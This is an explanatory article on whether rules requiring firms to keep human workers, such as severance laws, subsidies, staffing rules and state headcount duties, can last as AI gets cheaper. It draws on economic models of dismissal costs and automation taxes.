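# Whether mandated human employment can survive pervasive AI automation

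## What it means to require firms to keep human workers

An employment mandate is any rule that makes a firm keep or hire people it would otherwise do without. Governments have long used such rules to soften the effects of recessions and factory closures, and legislators have begun to write rules with job losses from artificial intelligence (AI) in mind. Employers in the United States cited AI for 142,393 job cuts in the first eleven months of 2026, 21% of all cuts (Giella, 2026, *These states require companies to admit AI is taking your job*).

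The rules so far are recent and mostly narrow. Few job-loss bills passed American state legislatures in 2025, according to Bloomberg Government's *Statehouse AI Job-Loss Solutions Range From Punitive to Positive* (2025), and governors vetoed California and Colorado measures that would have required human drivers in commercial delivery vehicles. California enacted several protections a year later. In October 2026, the General Office of China's State Council issued guidelines on AI and employment. They set out 18 tasks, including a mechanism to assess the employment risks of adopting AI, according to Xinhua's *China issues guidelines to promote employment amid AI advances* (2026).

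Any rule that requires firms to keep human workers has to survive as AI continues to get cheaper and better. How long it can survive depends a good deal on what it requires firms to do.

### Four instruments

Dismissal restrictions are the oldest of the instruments. Economists call them employment protection. These laws restrict dismissal or make it costly by requiring valid grounds, notice and severance pay, and by letting courts review the decision. A firm's dismissal cost is everything it pays or risks by ending a job, including delay and litigation. The European Commission's *Job retention schemes in perspective* discusses, for example, how some governments barred firms that took wage support during the pandemic from dismissing staff.

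A government can also pay firms to keep workers. Merchant (2026) reported in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that the state's Community NEWS Act of 2026 gives local news outlets a tax credit of $20,000 for each of their first five full-time reporters and $15,000 for each additional one. An outlet that replaces its reporters with software loses the credit. The more familiar version is the job-retention scheme, which uses public money to keep workers on the payroll when there is too little work. One such scheme, short-time work (*Kurzarbeit* in German), cuts workers' hours and replaces part of their lost pay.

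A state can expect a certain amount of hiring from the firms it owns. In June 2026, China urged its state-owned enterprises to offer more jobs as 12.7 million students prepared to graduate, according to *As millions graduate, China urges SOEs, internet firms to offer more jobs* (Nurmamat, 2026). Urging is weaker than ordering, but a state that owns a company can press its managers without passing a law, so headcount duties of this kind may barely appear in legislation.

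The last instrument is the staffing rule, which requires a person to do a given task or hold a given post. California's SB 928, for instance, requires the instructor of record for a California State University course to be a qualified person. The Office of Senator Sabrina Cervantes announced that the governor had signed it in *Cervantes’ Bill to Prevent California State University Faculty from Being Replaced*, which also cites similar laws from 2024 and 2025 for the state's community colleges.

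These instruments protect different things, which matters once workers start to leave. Employment protection covers a particular employee and ends when that employee retires. A staffing rule covers a post, whoever holds it. A headcount duty sets how many people a firm must employ but lets managers decide what they do. A subsidy lowers the cost of employing a worker but doesn't require the firm to employ anyone.

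### Keeping the person or keeping out the AI

In public, people arguing about "stopping AI from replacing workers" tend to conflate two demands. The first requires a firm to keep employing a person but lets it use any AI tools it likes. The second bars the firm from using AI for the task.

SB 928 is one of the permissive rules. University employees may still use AI tools to assist in operations and student services, according to the California Assembly Committee on Higher Education's analysis, *SB 928* (2026). The state's rule for schools, AB 2148, signed in June 2026, is also permissive. It began as sweeping restrictions on AI and other education technology, but legislators worried about implementation and cut it back to a requirement that staff and contractors in public schools be natural persons, according to Local News Matters' *New California law ensures K-12 students are being taught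 by humans* (2026).

Illinois went further for psychotherapy. Its law reserves therapy for licensed therapists and also limits how they may use AI, with fines of up to $10,000 per violation, Bloomberg Government reported. The Chinese guidelines also address how AI is used. According to Yicai Global's *China Issues Guidelines to Mitigate AI's Impact on Jobs* (2026), they call for care over the scope, pace and intensity of AI use in labour-intensive industries, and for introducing AI first in sectors with labour shortages or dangerous work.

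A rule that requires a human in the post but allows AI tools doesn't guarantee how many people will be employed. The provisions of SB 928 that the committee lists include no minimum number of faculty and no limit on class size, so a university could comply with fewer instructors, each using software to supervise more students. A ban on using AI for the task protects the quantity of human work much better, since people still have to work the hours, but the firm and its customers give up whatever the AI would have added.

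### The cost gap

How much a mandate costs depends on the cost gap, which is the wage of a worker minus the cost of having AI do the same work. Write *w* for the wage, *c* for the cost of the AI and *g* for the gap:

*g = w − c*

When *g* is negative, the person is cheaper and the firm would employ one anyway, so the mandate changes nothing, or as economists would say, it does not bind. When *g* is positive, the firm would rather use the AI, and obeying the mandate costs it *g* for every period that a person keeps doing the work. As AI gets cheaper, *c* falls and *g* rises, so the same mandate costs the firm more each year. If the AI cost nothing, *g* would equal the whole wage. The loss could be larger still if the AI also worked faster or better than the person, because the firm would forgo the extra output too.

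If somebody has to check and repair a model's output before it counts as "the same work", *c* must include the cost of that person's time as well as the price of running the model. Hong, Burnham and Bye (2026), in *We tried to automate Epoch*, gave leading models the regular tasks of their own employer, the research group Epoch AI, and graded the results by the standards for human staff. The best models met 65% of the criteria on average, which is still a failure for practical purposes because a person has to find and fix each mistake. However, a model could make an acceptable basic chart at the first attempt most of the time, so Epoch took that task out of the test and now partly automates it.

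Other measurements from the second half of 2026 give a similarly uneven picture. Frontier models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week, and the length of task they can manage doubles roughly every 3.6 months, according to an account of tests by the nonprofit METR from Faisal (2026), in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work*. On the Remote Labor Index, a set of 240 real freelance projects, the best agent produced work a paying client would accept on 16.1% of projects in July 2026, up from 2.5% the previous October, as the Chinese technology outlet 新智元 reported in *AI打工大排行* (2026). Yet none of the six models in a later round of Epoch's tests met the standard for its employees, as Hong (2026) found in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*

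A legislature can pass a staffing rule today for an occupation in which the gap is still negative, and the rule will appear to cost nothing. SB 928 passed the California Senate by 37 votes to none, and the committee had no registered opposition on file. The popularity of teachers may fully explain this, but a rule that does not yet cost anybody much would also be expected to meet little resistance. The vote is therefore little evidence of how much support the rule would have once the gap turns positive.

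The cost of a mandate also depends on whether it allows AI tools. Suppose a firm must keep a worker but may give the task to AI and move the worker to other work, worth *v* to the firm. The firm pays *w + c* and gets the task done plus *v*. Without the mandate it would pay only *c*, so the mandate costs it *w − v*. If the firm may not use AI for the task, the mandate costs it *w − c*. Allowing AI is therefore cheaper whenever the worker's other work is worth more than the AI costs. As the technology improves and *c* approaches zero, almost any useful work meets this condition, and banning AI for the task becomes more expensive relative to allowing it.

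Instruments that work through a fixed sum of money have a further weakness. A tax credit of $20,000 a year tips the decision only while the gap is smaller than $20,000. (If the gap is negative, the credit pays for a job that the outlet would have kept without it, which economists call a windfall effect.) Dismissal costs have a threshold of the same sort. In the simulated labour market of Fofanah (2026), in *Displacement Is Endogenous*, a firm replaces a worker with AI when the wage saving over twelve periods exceeds the cost of firing, *F*:

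*12 × (w − c) > F*

Under that rule, severance worth three periods' pay protects a worker until the AI costs less than three quarters of the wage. Severance worth twelve periods' pay would protect the worker at any price of AI. Most of the interesting cases lie in between, where a law that deters dismissal this year may not deter it in three years if the price of AI falls, even if the law stays the same.

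### Layoffs and hiring

AI can reduce employment even if firms dismiss no one, because they may not hire new people or replace those who leave. Job loss of this kind is called the hiring channel, and job loss from dismissals is called the layoff channel.

Fofanah's simulation separates jobs lost to firing from jobs lost because AI fills openings. In it, 300 human job seekers compete with AI systems for openings at 25 firms. With AI at 70% of the human wage and a modest firing cost, the arrival of AI leaves 12.2 fewer people in work. Fofanah then raises the firing cost until firms stop dismissing anyone, which amounts to a ban. This saves 7.2 of those jobs, but employment still falls by 5.0 because AI fills openings that people would have filled.

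The model only illustrates a mechanism. Its parameters do not come from any real labour market, and its wages cannot fall. In the model, a wider cost gap between humans and AI leads to smaller job losses overall, because cheaper AI makes firms expand and some of the new positions go to people. When AI costs as much as a human, firms dismiss nobody, but 27.7 fewer people have jobs because AI applicants find and fill vacancies more easily. The cost gap therefore measures what it costs a firm to obey a mandate, but it poorly predicts how many jobs the whole economy will lose.

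Employment protection restricts layoffs, but it may reduce hiring, since a firm that expects to want fewer people later has a reason not to hire staff it cannot easily dismiss. Staffing rules and headcount duties do affect hiring, at least as long as the firm wants the post to exist or the owner keeps checking the headcount.

### Three tests of survival

People can mean several things when they call a mandate durable, and a rule may be durable in one sense only.

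In the plainest sense, a mandate survives if no legislature repeals it, no court strikes it down, and officials keep enforcing it. This is the legal test. State laws in the US face some federal pressure. Bloomberg Government noted in October 2025 that the Trump administration had threatened to cut funding for states that regulate AI in ways that could stifle innovation.

The hiring test is whether people still get hired into the protected jobs. A rule that forbids a bank to dismiss any of its 100 clerks can fail this test. If 8% of the remaining clerks retire or resign each year and the bank gives their work to software, it will have 43 clerks after ten years. The rule is still in force and the bank has complied with it, but the bank has hired no clerks in that time, so the rule has not helped young people looking for those jobs.

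A mandate must also pass the payment test, which is whether someone keeps covering the cost gap. Owners may pay through lower profits, customers through higher prices, or taxpayers through subsidies. But owners can close the business or move it abroad, customers can switch to a new competitor that never had the staff, and a finance ministry can let a tax credit expire. State enterprises can hold out longer if they expect the state to cover their losses, which economists call a soft budget constraint, but the cost then falls on the public budget.

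### Why recessions are an imperfect guide

Much of the best evidence on paying or forcing firms to keep workers comes from recessions, when governments did it on a large scale and economists could compare firms that took part with those that didn't. Because recessions are temporary, this evidence may not apply to pervasive AI automation.

A hotel that lost its guests in the spring of 2020 had good reason to expect them back, and it would then want the same receptionists. *Job retention schemes in perspective* gives the main case for public support as sparing firms the cost of layoffs, rehiring and retraining, and preserving skills that are specific to the firm. According to the paper, the schemes work best in severe but short-lived downturns, with governments phasing them out as conditions improve. The pandemic schemes roughly followed this pattern, and the OECD's *Job retention schemes during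 the COVID-19 crisis* records that their use fell quickly once economic activity could resume. The subsidy was temporary, and it encouraged the hotel to keep workers whom it was already partly in its own interest to keep.

When an insurer's software can handle claims, there is no lost demand that will return and put its claims handlers back to work. As the software improves, the insurer has less reason to want them back, so the mandate conflicts more and more with the firm's interest. Keeping workers through a recession costs a monthly sum for a limited number of months. With AI, the monthly sum may grow and the payments may never end.

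The European Commission study does consider lasting decline, in firms that are no longer viable. For these firms, it advises against relying on short-time work alone, because this delays the movement of workers from shrinking firms and industries to growing ones. It recommends training and help with job search as well. But the insurer fits neither of the study's categories, because it is viable, perhaps more profitable than ever, and yet no longer has a commercial reason to keep the job.

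Some lessons from recessions should apply to AI automation better than others. Whether firms claim money for jobs that were never at risk depends on their incentives, which need not change with the length of the shock. The study's finding that conditions such as dismissal bans were associated with lower participation in the schemes need not depend on the shock's length either. But the argument that support can be generous because it will soon end does not apply to automation that lasts.

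How permanent the AI shock will be is itself uncertain. Korinek (2024), in *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI*, works out the extreme case, in which AI and robots can do any work a human can. In the industrial economy, output depends on capital *K* and labour *L*, scaled by technology *A*:

*Y = A F(K, L)*

Labour is the factor that is hard to multiply, and this scarcity is why wages rose so far. If machines *M* become perfect substitutes for workers, the equation changes to

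*Y = A F(K, L + M)*

and firms can add machines without limit. Labour is then no scarcer than machines are. It follows that an employer would pay a person no more than the machine costs, so in a free market the wage itself would fall until the cost gap closed, quite possibly at a wage nobody could live on. A mandate at the old wage would hold the gap open on purpose, and it would have to do so indefinitely.

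To study the consequences, Korinek assumes that such machines arrive. Without them, the gap will open at different times in different jobs. At Epoch, it has already opened for basic charts, but planning research experiments still requires a person. In 2026, a staffing rule would have cost very different amounts for those two tasks.

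## Models of dismissal costs when AI competes for jobs

Economists began studying dismissal costs in earnest in the 1980s, when unemployment stayed higher in Europe than in the United States and many of them suspected that laws making European workers hard to dismiss were to blame. Their models differ on whether such laws raise or lower employment. Most describe firms whose need for workers rises and falls with demand, and only the latest include AI.

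### Undoing severance pay with a lower starting wage

Lazear (1990) argues in *Job Security Provisions and Employment* that, in theory, lower starting pay can fully offset mandated severance pay. Suppose a law makes a firm pay six months' wages to any worker it dismisses, and the firm and a new recruit both put the chance of dismissal at 50%. On average, the firm expects to pay three months' wages and the recruit expects to receive them. If the recruit accepts starting pay that is lower by that amount in total, both can expect to be as well off as they would have been without the law.

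A lower starting wage offsets the cost of hiring, but the firm still saves six months' wages each time it decides not to dismiss a worker. Lazear's scheme also dealt with this, as Parsons (2011) explains in *Severance Pay Mandates*. The firm promises the worker the same payment in each period whether the job continues or ends, so dismissal costs the firm nothing extra. The worker pays for this promise in advance through a bond, which in practice means low starting pay.

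Few workers could afford this. They would in effect be lending their employer several months' pay, and most cannot borrow to do so. Lazear used this to explain why severance pay seemed to reduce employment in European data when theory allowed firms and workers to cancel it out. (Later studies found weaker effects. *What Have We Learned About the Employment Effects of Severance Pay?*, a 2003 re-examination with more years of data, found some support for higher unemployment but no real sign of harm to three other measures of employment.)

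Wage floors are another obstacle. Garibaldi and Violante (2005), in *The Employment Effects of Severance Payments with Wage Rigidities*, point to minimum wages, unions and industry-wide agreements, which can stop a recruit from accepting less. In their model, severance pay reduces unemployment if only established staff have fixed wages, but can increase it if recruits do. If a union sets one wage for everybody, it raises that wage to capture part of the dismissal cost, which makes recruits more expensive and increases unemployment.

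Workers and firms can also bargain away only the part of a dismissal cost that the worker receives. Garibaldi and Violante therefore split dismissal costs into a transfer to the worker and a "tax" that goes to anyone else, such as lawyers or the state. Their example is an Italian blue-collar worker with eight years' service who wins an unfair dismissal case after a year in court. Under the law of the time, this cost the firm 41 months' wages. The worker got 27, and the other 14 went on legal costs, social contributions and penalties. But a firm deciding whether to dismiss somebody doesn't know how the case will end. If half of cases settle and courts would find half of dismissals unfair, the expected cost falls to just under 19 months' wages, with about four fifths going to the worker.

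Competition from AI should make Lazear's bargain harder to reach. If AI can do a job for 70% of the usual wage, an employer who is free to choose between AI and a person will spend no more than that on a recruit. If the expected severance costs 10% of the usual wage, the recruit has to accept 60%. Any wage floor above this level blocks the deal, and severance pay then works as a tax on hiring people for the jobs that AI can do.

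### Why severance deters less when automation looks certain

Severance pay also costs a firm less than its face value, because a firm that pays today will not have to pay the same worker later. Parsons works this out for a firm that can dismiss a worker now or wait a period. Write *B* for the severance payment, *δ* for the value today of a dollar next period, *α* for the chance that the worker quits first, and *θ* for the chance that the firm will want to dismiss the worker next period anyway. The effective cost of dismissing now is

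*F = B × [1 − δ(1 − α)θ]*

With severance of six months' wages, *δ* at 0.95 and *α* at 0.08, dismissing a worker now effectively costs 5.5 months' wages if there is only a 10% chance that the firm will want to dismiss the worker next period. If the chance is 90%, it costs 1.3 months' wages, because the firm expects to pay the severance soon anyway.

Parsons had ordinary swings in demand in mind, but when applied to AI, the formula implies that severance pay deters a firm that doubts the software will work out much more than one that is sure it will automate the job within a year or two. The second firm is the one a legislature would most want to stop. The formula also assumes a flat payment, whereas most severance schemes pay more for longer service. Under those schemes, waiting increases the eventual payment, so a firm that expects to automate has a reason to dismiss people sooner.

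### Firing less and hiring less

Even if severance can't be bargained away, it may not reduce employment. Bentolila and Bertola's *Firing Costs and Labour Demand* (1990) models a firm that faces uncertain demand and must pay to dismiss people. The firm keeps workers in bad times that it would otherwise have let go, and hires fewer in good times because it may want to dismiss them later. In the model, dismissal costs reduce firing more than hiring, so average employment over the long run rises slightly.

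The reason is mostly timing. Suppose dismissal costs ten months' wages. A firm that dismisses a worker today pays the full amount immediately, while a firm that hires one may pay years later, or never if the worker leaves first. With a 40% chance of having to pay in eight years and a discount rate of 5%, the expected cost at the time of hiring is equivalent to only 2.7 months' wages.

This does not carry over well to jobs that firms expect to automate. If the same firm sees an 80% chance of dismissing the new worker in two years, the cost it counts when hiring rises to 7.3 months' wages, and the law discourages hiring almost as much as firing. Bentolila and Bertola similarly argued that high firing costs, together with slower and more uncertain growth and fewer voluntary departures, could explain part of how employment behaved in the largest European countries after the first oil shock. A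 steady loss of tasks to AI would be worse for a firm than slow growth was, at least if none of its other work expands.

### A dismissal tax in a whole economy

A model of one firm leaves out what workers would have done elsewhere. Hopenhayn and Rogerson (1993), in *Job Turnover and Policy Evaluation*, built a model of an entire economy to include this, and set its parameters using data on how individual firms grow and shrink. Each firm's productivity changes unpredictably, new firms enter and weak ones close. The government then taxes firms for every job they cut:

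*tax = τ × max(0, previous staff − current staff)*

Martinez's lecture slides *Hopenhayn & Rogerson (1993)* explain the effects of a tax on dismissals. Without the tax, every firm hires until its last worker adds as much as that worker costs. With the tax, a firm leaves its headcount unchanged when its productivity changes within a certain range. Firms that have become less productive keep too many people, more productive ones employ too few, and some firms that should close stay open. The tax slows reallocation, the movement of workers from shrinking firms and industries to growing ones.

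In Hopenhayn and Rogerson's simulation, a dismissal tax equal to one year's wages reduces employment by about 2.5%. They estimate the cost to households at more than 2% of consumption. *Barriers to Reallocation and Economic Growth* (Mukoyama and Osotimehin, 2018) reports that total factor productivity, a measure of how much an economy produces from given inputs, falls by 2%.

The employment figure depends on the assumption that the government returns the tax revenue to households, who can then afford to work less. Fang and Rogerson (2010), in *Online Appendix for Product Market Regulation and Market Work*, found that if dismissal costs use up real resources instead, as legal work does, their effect on hours worked is practically zero. Labour still ends up in the wrong firms, and households are still worse off.

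The welfare figure depends on leaving out the main reason for having such laws. Alvarez and Veracierto (1998) observe in *Search, Self-Insurance and Job-Security Provisions* that workers in Hopenhayn and Rogerson's model are fully insured and change jobs without a spell of unemployment, so a dismissal tax can only do harm. They built a model in which people who lose a job have to search for another, and live on savings and limited benefits in the meantime. In that model, severance payments still reduce productivity and average consumption, but they also reduce unemployment substantially, and people are much better off because they lose their jobs less often. Alvarez and Veracierto regard their results as an upper bound because their model leaves out wage bargaining, which could undo the payments. The two models give opposite welfare results for the same policy largely because they differ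 in how much a dismissed worker suffers.

AI could make that suffering worse, because jobs might be harder to find. But it might also reduce the gain from moving people between firms. A dismissal tax wastes labour by keeping workers from growing firms where they would produce more. If the growing firm would have used AI for that job too, the tax costs the economy less than the 1993 estimate suggests.

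Martinez notes that adjustment costs matter less when shocks are highly persistent, because a firm's best size then changes less often. If AI improved once and then stopped, the shock would be of this kind, and firms would pay for one round of dismissals. AI that keeps improving changes the best headcount repeatedly, so the tax would distort decisions every year.

Mukoyama and Osotimehin added research and innovation to the same framework to study growth rather than the level of output. A dismissal tax discourages new firms from innovating because it lowers their expected profits. Established firms may innovate more, partly because a firm with too many workers can avoid the tax by finding a better product for them to make, and partly because fewer newcomers threaten to displace it. In the baseline version, the lost innovation from new firms outweighs any gain from established ones, and growth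 slows by about as much as it would under a 5% tax on labour. A rough calculation by Mukoyama and Osotimehin suggests that the slower growth hurts consumers more than the one-off fall in output does. But the tax can speed up growth if new firms contribute little to it.

Canton (2026), in *Employment protection, adjustment costs, and technology adoption*, applies a model of this family to technologies such as AI. Firms have to restructure their workforce to adopt these technologies, and the cost of restructuring raises how productive a firm must be for adoption to be profitable. When that cost grows with firm size, even highly productive large firms may not adopt the technology. The technology spreads partly through new firms, which have no existing workforce to restructure. Employment protection would then keep people in work at established firms for as long as those firms can compete with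 firms that started out with AI.

### AI as a rival applicant

In the classic models, the only thing that a firm can do with a position is to give it to a person or leave it empty. In the simulation by Fofanah, AI systems apply for the same openings as people do. The 25 firms start with eight positions each, and the 300 people look for openings slowly and imperfectly. If *U* people are searching and there are *V* openings, the number of meetings between them is

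*M = 0.6 × √(U × V)*

and each meeting leads to one application. With 100 people searching and 49 openings, for example, 42 applications arrive. AI systems skip this stage. Each one without a position sends five applications every period, and the supply of them never runs out. A firm hires the cheapest adequate applicant, and takes the person if the costs are equal.

At the end of each period, if an adequate AI is available, firms use the rule introduced earlier, *12 × (w − c) > F*, to decide whether to replace their current employees.

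Set the wage at 1. An AI that costs 0.7 saves 0.3 per period, or 3.6 over twelve periods. That is more than a dismissal cost of 2, the value in the main version of the simulation, so the firm dismisses the worker. It is less than a dismissal cost of 8, which Fofanah treats as a ban. Rearranged, the rule says that protection fails once

*c < w − F/12*

Firms dismiss workers when AI costs less than 0.83 of the wage if the dismissal cost is 2, and less than a third of the wage if it is 8. At 0.3, for instance, the saving is 8.4, which exceeds the dismissal cost of 8, so dismissals begin again. The "ban" therefore prevents dismissals only while AI costs at least a third of the wage, and Fofanah never simulates AI at less than 0.7.

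The twelve-period horizon also makes the law look more effective, because a firm that replaces a worker with AI keeps saving for as long as it would otherwise have employed someone. If the firm looks 36 periods ahead, an AI that costs 0.7 per period saves it 10.8, so a dismissal cost of 8 no longer deters it from replacing the worker.

Fofanah ran each setting 30 times, with and without AI, using the same random numbers for both. In the main version, with AI at 0.7, 12.2 jobs are lost (95% confidence interval 10.5 to 13.9) and the unemployment rate rises by 4.1 percentage points. The hiring channel accounts for 5.0 of the lost jobs and the layoff channel for 7.2.

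Firms dismiss about 22 people per run, and 94% of them find another job at some point. Only about four are out of work at the end. The layoff channel reduces employment by more than four jobs because dismissed workers return to the queue, where they compete with everyone else for openings that AI often wins. Protecting one person's job therefore also helps other job seekers, a benefit that a count of layoffs doesn't include.

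Job losses rise with the price of AI even as dismissals stop:

| AI cost (wage = 1) | Saving over 12 periods | Dismissals per run | Positions at all firms | Fewer people employed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.7 | 3.6 | 22 | 312 | 12.2 |
| 0.8 | 2.4 | 22 | 297 | 20.9 |
| 0.9 | 1.2 | 0 | 290 | 22.4 |
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 | 277 | 27.7 |

As the price of AI falls from 0.9 to 0.8, the saving passes the dismissal cost of 2, and dismissals jump from none to 22 per run. The total loss of jobs hardly changes, because firms also expand a little. A government that watched only layoffs would see a sudden crisis, although most of the jobs had already been lost through reduced hiring. At price parity, a dismissal law could not have prevented any of the loss.

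How far cheap AI makes firms expand depends on the elasticity of demand, which measures how much more customers buy when the price falls. In the simulation, the revenue from a firm's *n*th position is

*MR(n) = 1.2 × (8/n)^(1/ε)*

where *ε* is the elasticity. Consider a firm deciding whether to double in size by adding a sixteenth position. If *ε* is 2, the position brings in 0.85, which would cover an AI at 0.7 but not a person at 1. If *ε* is 8, it brings in 1.10, so even a person is worth hiring. If *ε* is 1.5, it brings in 0.76, which barely covers the AI.

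Fewer jobs are lost when demand is more elastic. At an elasticity of 1.5, 21.6 fewer people have jobs, 13.0 from reduced hiring and 8.6 from layoffs. At 4 the loss is 2.2, and at 8 it is indistinguishable from zero. AI does about a third of the work in every case. The law matters least where demand is most elastic, because few people lose their jobs there even without it. Where demand is least elastic, stopping all dismissals prevents only 40% of the job losses, compared with 59% in the main version.

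Other changes to the set-up make less difference. Cutting AI applications from five per period to one reduces the rise in unemployment at price parity only from 9.2 points to 8.5. When AI is priced at 0.7, the same cut makes unemployment worse, because AI systems that fail to win new positions take existing ones instead, which increases dismissals. Rejecting more AI applicants has almost no effect because another one is always waiting. A rule that limited automated applications would therefore do little to reduce unemployment in this market.

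These results come from a single author's stylised simulation, in which more than a quarter of people are out of work even before AI arrives. The confidence intervals reflect only random variation between runs, not uncertainty about the assumptions. Because wages are fixed, the simulation excludes both Lazear's bargain and any attempt by workers to undercut the AI. The finding that cheaper AI displaces fewer people covers only prices from 0.7 to 1.0. The simulation does not show whether it would hold at 0.3 or 0.05, where AI prices may well end up.

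The most important omission for dismissal law is that firms in the simulation ignore dismissal costs when deciding whether to open a position. They compare only the position's revenue with the expected cost of filling it. Firms therefore never hold back from hiring people for fear of having to dismiss them, which is the effect that Lazear, and Bentolila and Bertola, set out to explain. The 5.0 jobs lost through hiring come entirely from AI winning openings. If firms also became reluctant to hire people, the ban would save fewer than 7.2 jobs. The simulation also fixes the number of firms at 25, so Canton's new firms cannot enter and take customers from those that kept their staff.

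## Models of whether automation should be slowed, and by what means

A firm replaces people with AI because it expects to gain. Stopping it is economically justified only if part of the cost falls on others, or if the job is worth more than what it produces. Economists have modeled both cases. Most of these models support a tax on automation, often a temporary one, and very few include a rule about headcount.

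### How firms can automate more than is good for them

*The AI Layoff Trap* (Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas, 2026) bases its model on the fact that workers are also customers. An industry has *N* identical firms, each with the same number of tasks and one worker per task. Automating a task saves the firm *s = w − c*, the gap between the worker's cost and the AI's. Each further task is harder to automate than the last, and a constant *k* measures how quickly the difficulty rises.

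Workers spend a share *λ* of their income on the industry's products. A worker who loses a job recovers a share *η* of the old wage through a new job or benefits. Each automated task therefore removes from the industry's sales

*ℓ = λ(1 − η)w*

The firms share this loss equally, so the firm that automated the task loses only *ℓ/N*. If it has already automated a share *α* of its tasks, automating slightly more changes its profit at the rate

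*s − ℓ/N − kα*

The firm stops when this reaches zero, at *α = (s − ℓ/N)/k*. If all the firms decided together, they would count the whole of *ℓ* and stop earlier, at *(s − ℓ)/k*.

The first formula does not depend on what other firms do. Each firm does best by automating this much whatever its rivals choose, so a voluntary agreement to automate less would fail even if every manager could foresee the damage.

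If the wage is 1, AI costs 0.3, workers spend half their income in the industry, and they recover 30% of lost wages, then *s* is 0.7 and *ℓ* is 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35. With very many firms, *ℓ/N* approaches zero, and each firm automates 0.7/*k* of its tasks. This is twice the efficient rate of 0.35/*k*, which would leave all the firms better off.

If *k* is 1, the firms automate 70% of tasks instead of 35%. At 35%, their profits would rise by about 6% of the original wage bill. At 70%, lost sales and the cost of integrating the AI use up the entire saving, so profits are the same as with no automation. If there were seven firms, they would automate 65% of tasks. A monopolist would stop at 35% because it bears the whole loss.

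Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas test six remedies. A basic income and a tax on profits change how much firms earn but not what they gain from automating one more task, so neither slows automation. Retraining and worker shareholding reduce excess automation but don't eliminate it, and bargaining between firms works only if every firm joins. A tax on each automated task eliminates the excess if it equals the loss that falls on rivals, *ℓ(1 − 1/N)*, or 0.35 in the example. An imprecise tax still helps. The loss from excess automation grows with the square of the excess, so a tax half the right size removes three quarters of that loss.

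Severance pay affects the firm's decision much as the tax does. In the example, a payment of 0.35 would also cut automation to 35%. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas still call it a partial remedy, because firms that had to pay it would jointly want to automate even less. But their model has only one period, so it overstates how much a one-off payment deters firms, much as Fofanah's short horizon does.

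Their abstract states that only an automation tax can correct the problem, but this holds among the six remedies they test, which do not include a headcount quota. In their equations, a law requiring every firm to keep people in 65% of its tasks would have the same effect on automation as the tax, because the firms are identical. The model therefore supports a mandate about as well as it supports a tax, though this may not hold if firms differ.

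However, the support weakens as AI improves. The price of AI does not appear in *ℓ*, so when AI gets cheaper, *s* rises and so does the level of automation that is jointly optimal for firms. In the example, firms would jointly prefer no automation only while AI costs more than 65% of the wage. If AI were free, they would want to automate 65% of tasks, and if integration also became easier and *k* fell to 0.65, they would want to automate all of them. A mandate justified by lost demand should therefore loosen as AI improves, though its supporters usually have roughly the opposite in mind.

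### Whether the spending disappears

Firms in the basic model produce the same output however much they automate, so when spending falls, the price falls and customers get the same goods for less money. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas measure welfare as wages plus profits, which leaves out what customers gain. They concede that this understates the benefits of AI that raises output, but it also understates the benefits of automation in the basic model, where part of what they count as waste is a transfer from firms to buyers.

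The basic model also assumes that owners spend none of their profits in the industry. The problem vanishes once the share they spend there reaches *ℓ/s*, which is half in the example and 35% if AI is free. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas argue that the problem would be worse in a model with several industries, because layoffs in one industry reduce sales in all of them. But owners' spending and investment would also reach other industries, so it is less clear than they suggest that the problem would be worse.

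In *Preparing for the (Non-Existent?) Future of Work*, Korinek and Juelfs (2022) call it a fallacy that an economy needs wage earners as customers. People can buy things with income from capital or with benefits, and firms can buy machines to make more machines. This shows that a highly automated economy could function, but not that the transition to it would be smooth.

The result also depends on what happens to people who lose their jobs. If they recover their full wage elsewhere, *η* is 1 and firms automate the right amount. If they find better-paid work, firms automate too little and the government should subsidise AI. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas think *η* is below 1 in most economies, because past studies found large and lasting losses of earnings. They acknowledge that AI has not yet displaced people on the scale their model requires. Falling profits during mass layoffs would be the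 sign to look for, since cheaper technology normally raises profits.

Fornaro and Wolf (2026), in *Macroeconomic Policies for AI*, also model firms that ignore how their layoffs reduce other firms' sales, but they include a central bank. Automation moves income from workers, who spend all of it, to owners, who save much of theirs, and this can cause a slump if the bank does not react. If the bank keeps the economy at full employment, the same technology produces a boom, and workers' consumption rises in the medium run even though their share of income falls.

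The central bank may not manage this alone. Real wages have to fall at first, and because money wages are slow to fall, prices have to rise. Later, weak consumer demand may call for interest rates below zero. Fornaro and Wolf recommend employment subsidies or lower labour taxes to help with both problems. These make it cheaper to employ people for the tasks that remain, but they do not slow automation, because the model assumes that firms always automate every task they can. Lost demand is therefore a much stronger reason to support employment in general than to reserve particular tasks for people.

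### Reasons that expire

Other arguments for slowing automation concern the workers themselves. In *Inefficient Automation*, Beraja and Zorzi (2022) point out that displaced workers take time to move to new occupations and cannot borrow much in the meantime. Firms ignore that automation cuts these workers' incomes early in the transition, when they most need to borrow. Slowing automation raises welfare by 4% in their model, and the gains remain important even with generous social insurance. Unlike the layoff trap, which requires competition, this problem would arise even with a single firm.

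Lehr and Restrepo (2024), in *Optimal Gradualism*, recommend temporary taxes on trade and technology, because workers suffer less when a shock arrives gradually. They argue that Colombia's 1990 trade liberalisation should have been slower. Hemenway Falk and Tsoukalas also cite a model by Guerreiro, Rebelo and Teles (2022), in which the best tax on robots declines to zero because displaced workers eventually retire and younger ones choose their occupations knowing what robots can do.

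All three arguments justify slowing automation only temporarily. None of the models includes a mandate, but their logic fits employment protection better than staffing rules. Protected employees chose their occupation before they knew AI would take it over, whereas a staffing rule keeps drawing young people into work that exists only because of the law.

Temporary measures to slow automation could still last a long time with AI. If AI reaches new occupations every few years, the case for a temporary measure applies to each in turn, and the economy as a whole may always have at least one such measure in place.

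Acemoglu, Manera and Restrepo argue that automation should be taxed because the last tasks firms automate add little to productivity but still displace workers. Lower taxes on labour would also help. Their argument applies to AI that is barely better than a person, and for any given task it weakens as the cost gap between AI and human labour widens.

Arguments about inequality can justify slowing automation for longer. Costinot and Werning (2023) support taxing robots on distributional grounds, which hold for as long as automation favours the better-off and the government lacks a cheaper way to redistribute. *Automation, Income Incidence, and Capital Accumulation in Incomplete Markets* (2026) models a scenario where automation raises the incomes of highly skilled workers and lowers everyone else's. In the long run, consumption is lower and there is 20% less capital than if firms had automated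 nothing. The tax that prevents this is in practice a ban, because it stops automation completely and collects no revenue.

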